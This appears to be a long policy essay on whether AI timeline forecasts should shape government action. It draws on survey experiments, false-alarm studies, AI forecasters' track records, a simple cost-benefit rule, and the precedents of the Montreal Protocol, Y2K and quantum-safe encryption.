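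In November 2005, when bird flu was killing people in Asia, George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided about $6 billion over the following months. In December 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion to fight Ebola. When Zika spread in 2016, Barack Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, and until then his officials had to use money left over from Ebola. After Ebola, Obama had also created a White House office for pandemics. Donald Trump's staff merged it into another office in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 reached the United States.

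Covid killed more than a million Americans, and Congress approved more than $4 trillion in response. In March 2022 Joe Biden asked for $88 billion over five years, about 2% of that sum, to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress did not provide it, and in 2023 it took back about $27 billion in unspent Covid money as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. Voters were tired of the subject, and the parties disagreed bitterly about how governments had handled it. Ignorance of the danger can't be the main reason Congress didn't fund the plan, because officials had just lived through the pandemic.

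Still, each panic had some lasting effect. In 2006, during the bird flu scare, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In 2020 it helped finance several Covid vaccines. An agency with staff and a legal mandate is harder to cut than a one-off grant, and it can respond when people next pay attention. People who want preparation for advanced AI may therefore get more from a short period of public attention by asking for an institution than for a large sum of money.

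### Whether a nearer date makes people care

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether people respond to forecasts that a disaster is close. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many jobs, including software engineering, teaching and nursing, by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

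According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about losing jobs. They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. If nearness created urgency, the group that read "2026" should have been the most alarmed and the keenest on government action. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

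Accounts of which forecast date worried people most are unreliable. UC Merced's press release about the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports in one passage that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and in another that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. It also reports that the forecasts did little to change people's own estimates of when jobs would be lost.

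The experiment can rule out a large effect of a near date on opinion, but not a shift of a few percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

Respondents may not have believed the early dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 sounded more credible than imminent disruption, and the public expects slower progress than specialists. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Support for some of the policies may also have been high already, leaving little room for a forecast to raise it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the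 general public supports retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income, while experts strongly favour narrower measures such as retraining.

People seem to respond more to a description of what AI will do than to a date. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and that government should protect workers. This raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points.

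Even in the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. But while about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three petitions about AI and automation, only about 3% went to the website and signed. Optimistic or balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one did not increase activism enough to offset this. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said so little about AI, since a politician who raises the subject may change some opinions without gaining any active supporters.

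Some critics of AI warnings worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments, run between February and June 2024, involved 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

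Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest study did not find this difference. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

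An individual can worry about both AI catastrophe and more immediate harms such as fraud or hacking. A legislature has a harder time addressing both, because a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. Hoes and Gilardi did not study this constraint, but their results give politicians who fear catastrophe a reason to begin with fraud or hacking, which voters already consider more likely.

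### Urgency and plans

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, once told people concerned about AI that forecasting dates was probably not the best use of their time, because many of the policies they wanted would be sensible whether AGI came in five years or twenty. He later changed his mind, and now thinks that "most policymakers won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent", and that if it is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. He compares AI with Covid, which came after many warnings about pandemics.

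In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert disagrees with someone who wanted to tell diplomats, publicly and loudly, that humanity could be finished within two or three years. He thinks this approach wrongly assumes that officials are all alike, and that it backfires with a diverse audience. He would rather be useful to officials than put more pressure on them.

The pandemic budgets partly support Brundage's claim, since the money came when people were frightened. Menon and Zhang's results count against a simple version of it, that announcing a near date is enough to make people feel the urgency. But they surveyed members of the public, who read a few paragraphs and had no decision to make. An official can question the forecaster for an hour and ask other advisers whether the forecast is sound. The survey was also about jobs rather than catastrophe. It took place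 more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face and an election in which most voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a major factor. A forecast that sounded far-fetched in March 2024 might be more persuasive now.

Researchers can survey officials, as Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) did in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. But nobody seems to have given officials different AI timelines at random and compared what they did next. That experiment would test Brundage's claim directly.

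His "won't act unless" is too strong in any case. Brazilian mayors adopted reminder letters for taxpayers after hearing that they were cheap and worked, without feeling any urgency about them. Urgency is probably necessary for expensive or disputed measures, but it may not be enough. JD Vance had read *AI 2027* and was worried by it, but could not see what the United States could safely do.

Leicht complains that too few people turn forecasts into political strategy. He thinks the campaigners of 2023 should have foreseen that growing commercial use of AI would turn governments against strict rules, and that a close alliance with one party would put Biden's order at risk when the other won. Some people in the field told him that such planning happens in secret, but he doubts it because he sees no sign of it in what they did afterwards.

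Leicht expects windows for policy change to open at moments such as the first major misuse of AI or the first layoffs that the public clearly blames on it. An organisation can't prepare equally well for all of them. One that expects job losses first should ally itself with unions and develop plans for displaced workers years ahead, so that it has credibility when the layoffs come. If misuse comes first, the organisation may become irrelevant. Leicht accepts that risk because other groups will have prepared for other outcomes. If every group tries to prepare for all of them, he thinks, unions or the defence establishment will take over the debate when a window opens.

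Menon and Zhang's experiment is about people who write plans, not the audience for a forecast, so it does not test this argument. If anything, their result suggests that forecasts are more useful for preparation than for persuasion. Kingdon's and Birkland's cases also support the view that people with a proposal ready do best.

The weak point in Leicht's advice is that AI forecasters may not be able to predict windows at all. They would have to know what the public will notice and in what order, which is a different skill from extrapolating what models can do. The AI Futures Project thinks its biggest error in *AI 2027* was about public attention to AI. When American voters turned against the industry in 2026, the people best prepared to use the moment were local campaigners who had a 25-megawatt limit to put on the ballot.

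## Past errors, false alarms and when waiting is reasonable

An official who sets a forecast aside may be remembering earlier ones that failed. Someone who acted on every prominent warning of scarcity since the late 1960s would have prepared for famines and metal shortages that never came, and for a geological decline in world oil output that has not happened yet. How much attention the next warning deserves depends on how often forecasters are wrong and how much it costs to prepare.

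### A bet on metals and a misread book

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, largely because farmers grew much more food. Julian Simon, an American economist, believed that people would keep finding substitutes for anything scarce, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him.

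The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's bet with Ehrlich is weak evidence that warnings of scarcity are wrong, though Simon's admirers still cite it as proof. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists repeated the calculation for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and Ehrlich would have won in most of them. Metal prices also had little to do with what Ehrlich feared most. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, on 15 mostly environmental trends. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself.

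Old forecasts can be held against people for decades. The physicist John Holdren, one of Ehrlich's partners in the bet, became Barack Obama's science adviser in 2009. At his confirmation hearing, Senator David Vitter questioned him about his alarming predictions from the 1970s and 1980s, but the Senate confirmed him.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) has a similar reputation but deserves it less. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and resources affect one another. Most runs of the model ended in collapse before 2100 unless people deliberately limited growth. A separate table showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. Reserves equal to *s* years of current use last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years if use grows at an annual rate *r*. Known oil reserves would last 31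 years if use stayed constant, but only 20 if it grew by 3.9% a year. At that growth rate, five times as much oil would last only 50 years.

Meadows and colleagues meant to show how little difference a large discovery makes when consumption keeps growing. Critics took the 20-year figure by itself and claimed *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that the world would run out of oil by 1992. Matt Simmons, the investment banker who predicted an early oil peak, read the book in about 2000 and was surprised to find no prediction that anything would run out by then.

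Economists had better grounds for objecting, because the model contained no prices and, they thought, allowed too little for invention. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed the book's standard scenario fairly closely. But the collapse in that scenario comes later, so the data could not show whether it would happen. Many people regard the book as refuted even though nobody has yet been able to test its main claim.

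It is hard to measure how much a failed forecast reduces trust in later ones. Some of the best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, two economists, found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. A minister who hears about AGI a few times a year is in a different position from a family that hears a siren every spring, but both have reason to learn from false alarms.

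### Counting false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies of governments ignoring early warnings about dangers such as asbestos. Its editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes their own search for such cases.

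The researchers searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works. They then compared each allegation with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where no panel had reported, with national reviews and journal articles.

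Their definition came from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. In another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. Most of the rest had led to no regulation, involved a risk that critics had defined too narrowly, or involved a measure that replaced one risk with another.

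Only four cases met the definition of a false alarm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the programme caused some deaths. American regulators acted against the sweetener saccharin because they wrongly believed it caused cancer in people. They were also slow to permit food irradiation. In 1971 farmers planted too much maize because they expected a leaf disease to destroy much of the crop.

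Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, disputed their definition of a false alarm in an article published by Cambridge Network. It objected that the definition excluded any scare that had not led to regulation, and that the required level of confidence was subjective. It also complained that Hansen and Tickner's chapter treated the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism as undecided. The chapter's discussion lists that link as an alarm without regulation.

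The false vaccine scare led some parents to leave their children unprotected. It would also have made people warier of the next health warning, whether or not any government acted on the scare.

The review also counts some exaggerated warnings as real risks. Acid rain is one example because it damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although a 1996 federal assessment found no known harm to most forests.

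Four out of 88 also doesn't mean that 5% of warnings are false, because the 88 were accusations, not a sample of warnings. The review found few cases in which regulators acted on a danger that science later ruled out, even though its list came largely from critics of regulation. It offers little evidence about whether warnings get dates right. A danger that arrived thirty years late would still count as a real risk, but a government that had prepared for the original date might have wasted most of its money.

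### How AI forecasters have done

AI has a reputation for missed predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past forecasts for the American funder Open Philanthropy, found that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

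Later writers have exaggerated this optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

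Muehlhauser has the impression that the field learned from its early failures, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. It was reasonable for British officials to be sceptical in the 1970s, when the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. But the early failures are a poor reason to distrust forecasters now, because their recent errors have mostly been to underestimate progress.

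Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 about when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. The writer Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in about 2023. The 2016 panel did well, with six forecasts too early and six too late. AI had reached nine milestones sooner than the 2022 panel's median forecast and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside that panel's 90% confidence intervals.

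AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. An AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a delay that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always says "six years" can look prescient or foolish depending on when they are asked. The median forecast moved by three years between the surveys, whereas it would have moved by zero if respondents had kept to their dates and by six if they had kept to their delays.

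Forecasters did no better at predicting AI scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI researchers and superforecasters predicted these scores. Both groups underestimated progress, and some results fell in the extreme upper tail of their forecasts. The AI researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

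This pattern has continued. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues could still list FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models remained well below experts. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Test scores are easier to predict than AI's effects on jobs or security, which should matter more to officials. Forecasters have underestimated scores, but that does not mean their predictions for AGI are also too late. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

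*AI 2027* erred slightly in the opposite direction, by the AI Futures Project's own grading. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* that 2027 was already an early date for illustration, not Kokotajlo's median, when he and his co-authors were writing the scenario.

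Many newspapers nevertheless reported the scenario as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes quietly, much as critics of *The Limits to Growth* did after 1992. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point from which they can complain that the event hasn't happened.

### Whether officials should use risk probabilities at all

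Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, have a more basic objection, which would hold even if forecasters had a good record on milestones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to justify doing so to them. They argue that a probability of human extinction from AI can't provide that justification because none of the three ways of estimating it works.

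Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

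A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of remote dangers are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell confidently which is better. So someone could exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record. The same method imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to overestimate small probabilities.

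Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. They accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are well defined and matter outside the laboratory.

A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a similar point in a footnote by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

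An official who calls a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number has still estimated it, only less clearly. Ministers read a similarly vague estimate, "a significant risk", in the British oil review.

The argument is also weaker against timelines than against extinction risk, because forecasters can test their predictions about the steps towards AGI. Such tests showed that the 2022 panel underestimated how fast AI would progress. Small asteroid impacts help researchers estimate how often large ones happen, and incidents like the Hugging Face attack may begin to do the same for AI accidents, although nobody yet has a sound way to infer the frequency of large accidents from small ones.

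Even with a reliable probability, an official has to weigh what a policy would achieve against what it would cost.

### A rule for acting now

Let *C* be the cost of acting now and *L* the loss if the event comes and nobody has prepared. Let *e* be the share of *L* that preparation avoids. Finally, let *p* be the probability that the event falls in the period when starting now helps and starting later does not. Acting now is then worthwhile if

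*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

As an illustration, if *L* is 50 and *e* is 0.4, preparation saves 20 when it is ready in time. A measure that costs 1 is then justified if *p* is above 5%, and one that costs 10 only if *p* is above 50%.

An official can use the rule to decide how much weight to give past errors. Suppose a forecaster puts *p* at 20%, and the official halves it to 10% because similar forecasts have failed. She should still buy the measure that costs 1, but not one that costs 3, which needs a *p* of 15%. She would have bought both if she had trusted the forecast. Distrust can therefore justify rejecting an expensive measure, but she would have to discount the forecast much more heavily to reject a cheap one.

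The definition of *p* matters because a measure can come too late as well as too early. Suppose everyone knows that AGI will arrive at the start of 2030. A government can begin preparing at the start of 2027 or wait until the start of 2029.

| Time the measure takes | Ready if started in 2027 | Ready if started in 2029 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 | 0%, since either start is in time |
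| 2 years | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | 100% |
| 5 years | Start of 2032 | Start of 2034 | 0%, since both starts are too late |

The forecast is perfect in all three rows, but it gives a reason to start immediately only in the second. A warning three years ahead is too late for a measure that takes five years, even if the warning is accurate.

The same thing happens with a realistic forecast. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Suppose a government can start a measure in January 2027 or January 2031. If the measure takes two years, *p* is the 35% between January 2029 and January 2033, so with the same illustrative numbers it is worth paying up to 7. If it takes ten years, it won't be ready until January 2037 at the earliest, so *p* is less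 than the remaining 24%. A measure that costs 5 needs a *p* of at least 25%, so it is worth its cost if it takes two years but not if it takes ten. Campaigners who persuade an official that AGI is very near may therefore also persuade her to drop slow measures.

The simple rule assumes that an official who waits will never pay *C*. If she may have to pay it later anyway, the expected extra cost of acting now is less than *C*. Suppose a measure costs 10 and there is a 60% chance that she will end up buying it within a few years even if she waits. Ignoring interest, acting now costs an expected 4 more than waiting, so the threshold for acting falls from 50% to 20%. Waiting gives her a chance to learn that she doesn't need the measure, which is worth most when good evidence will arrive soon.

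Nobody has reliable values of *L* or *e* for AI, but the rule still helps identify where people disagree. JD Vance seems to have taken the danger in *AI 2027* seriously but had doubts about *e*, because he thought a pause might achieve little if China kept developing AI. A more alarming forecast would not have resolved those doubts.

The rule also gives poor guidance when the loss is enormous. If *L* is 50,000 instead of 50, a measure that costs 10 is justified at any *p* above 0.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational. Such reasoning makes the decision depend on very small probabilities, which nobody can check. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

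### Policies for any date and policies for one

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues avoid much of this problem by separating policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first kind includes building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track what they can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. Under the rule, these policies have a low net cost because they are useful even if AGI never arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies by much the same test, so an official can adopt such policies without deciding who is right about the risk.

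Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if they are long. Sarma and colleagues want officials to admit such assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds. They suggest, for example, that officials should rethink long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led about a quarter of the work of building their successors. That measure differs from the one Sarma and colleagues suggest, but it is close enough to make the question of whether to rethink long timelines urgent.

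They don't want such thresholds to trigger policies automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other tests, which would once have seemed remarkable, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Officials also have to prepare some responses before they need them. A government can wait to see whether AI destroys jobs before it pays for retraining, but setting up the benefits and training programmes takes years.

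The distinction has limits. Evaluators and monitoring systems cost money that could go to present problems, and many of these preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right. The most disputed proposals, such as a licence to train large models or a pause, are not robust in this sense, because they have serious drawbacks and most of their benefit depends on AI being dangerous soon.

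Ord's essay for Forethought is about how to plan when the date is so uncertain. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The second is that most forecasters described as having short or long timelines also have wide ranges.

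Ord thinks officials commonly make two mistakes with this uncertainty. Some pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Others wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until only a crude response is possible. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready.

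But he also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first. The book would then keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He adds that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. He advises against tailoring plans too closely to today's politicians and companies, since both may have changed by 2035.

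A broad forecast is harder to discredit than one that names a single year, but it may also be less persuasive. Ord himself imagines a policymaker concluding that the forecasters have no idea when AI will arrive, and calls this a pretty good summary. If Brundage is right that most policymakers act only when a situation seems urgent, many would put off acting on a broad forecast.

On Ord's figures, waiting would be a mistake for measures that are slow but fairly inexpensive. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by about 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038, which means a 30% chance that it arrives between those dates. A measure that takes five years would be ready by about 2031 if started now and by about 2038 if started seven years later, so *p* is about 30%. With the illustrative loss of 50 and *e* of 0.4, starting now is worthwhile if it costs up to 6.

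## Dated warnings that did change policy

Governments have sometimes started slow measures early, while the evidence still left many questions unanswered. They did so for the depletion of the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer problem and the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

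Scientists could not agree on how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The estimate was at its lowest shortly before governments acted. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine, and others blamed unusual winds or the solar cycle. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the delegates left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it.

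On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole announced that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest.

It helped that only a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back after 1980, when the Reagan administration made regulation unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it publicly supported an international limit. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists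 reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The new evidence probably persuaded DuPont, since nothing else changed in those three weeks. But the company also expected to sell the replacements at higher prices and with fewer competitors, so it had less to lose than an oil company asked to give up oil.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, nearly all from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on forecasts for more than a century and on the dollar value of a life, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the benefit estimates were fifty times too high.

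The treaty has cut production of the chemicals it controls by about 99%. Its members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, paid poorer countries to switch, and tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In 2022 a United Nations assessment projected that ozone over the Antarctic would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065.

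### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, such a program might read the year as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about the problem in the 1970s, but few organisations did much until the 1990s, when Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, took up the subject.

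The Year 2000 computer problem had a known date, which no forecaster of oil or AI can offer, but nobody knew how many systems would fail or how badly. Some failed early, including the tills at a Michigan greengrocer, which crashed in the mid-1990s when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

In February 1998 Bill Clinton put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of the American response to the Year 2000 computer bug. Federal agencies had to report every quarter how many of their roughly 6,000 critical systems they had repaired and tested. The Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose their preparations, and Congress limited the liability of companies that shared what they learned. The federal government spent more than $8 billion. The Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from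 $300 billion to $600 billion.

Very little went wrong. The Pentagon could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

People have argued ever since about whether the repairs were needed. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, pointed out that there were few failures in countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent much less, or in small businesses that had done almost nothing. He thought most organisations should have repaired their critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and that everyone benefited when American companies corrected software they sold around the world.

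Engineers found and corrected many real faults, and a bank could not sensibly have waited for its accounts to fail. But if most of the spending had been necessary, those who did not spend should have had more trouble than they did. The world probably overspent, though nobody can say by how much.

### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

The closest match to an AI timeline is a warning about quantum computers, because nobody knows when a sufficiently powerful one will exist. Banks, websites and governments use public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The best-known system, RSA, is safe because no ordinary computer can find the prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could. The quantum computers built since then are too small and error-prone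 to do it.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for both quantum and classical computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in 2016 and published the first standards for it in August 2024.

A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If

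*x* + *y* > *z*,

migration is already late.

Suppose a foreign ministry sends cables that must stay secret for 10 years. It begins an eight-year migration to new encryption at the start of 2027, and a computer that can break the old encryption appears at the start of 2039, so *x* is 10, *y* is 8 and *z* is 12. Since *x* + *y* is 18, six more than *z*, the ministry started six years too late. The last cables under the old encryption go out at the end of 2034 and should stay secret until the end of 2044, but anyone who recorded them can read them from 2039. Every cable sent under the old encryption after the start of 2029 can also be read before its 10 years are up. To protect them all, the ministry needed to begin at the start of 2021.

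Replacing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is less urgent. A forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so *x* is zero, and the same eight-year migration finishes four years early.

The formula treats *z* as known, but forecasters can give only probabilities. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA within a given number of years. The experts' average estimate was 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. Each average is a range because the experts chose from broad bands, and the two ends come from cautious and generous readings of those bands. The ministry is late if the machine arrives within 18 years, so on these figures it is more likely than not to be late.

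A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had reported a 19 to 34% chance within 10 years. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, warns against reading much into the rise, because the panel had shrunk from 37 people in 2023 to 26, the middle band ran from 30 to 70%, and nobody on the panel was based in China. He prefers to track how many qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) the attack needs. Published estimates fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025, and then to under 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. Mosca and Piani work for a company that advises on quantum threats, and Ivezic runs a quantum consultancy, so all three benefit if clients are worried.

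Official views were less alarming. The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026) quotes GAO's statement that experts consider the probability within the next 10 years "low".

### Deadlines for a machine that does not exist

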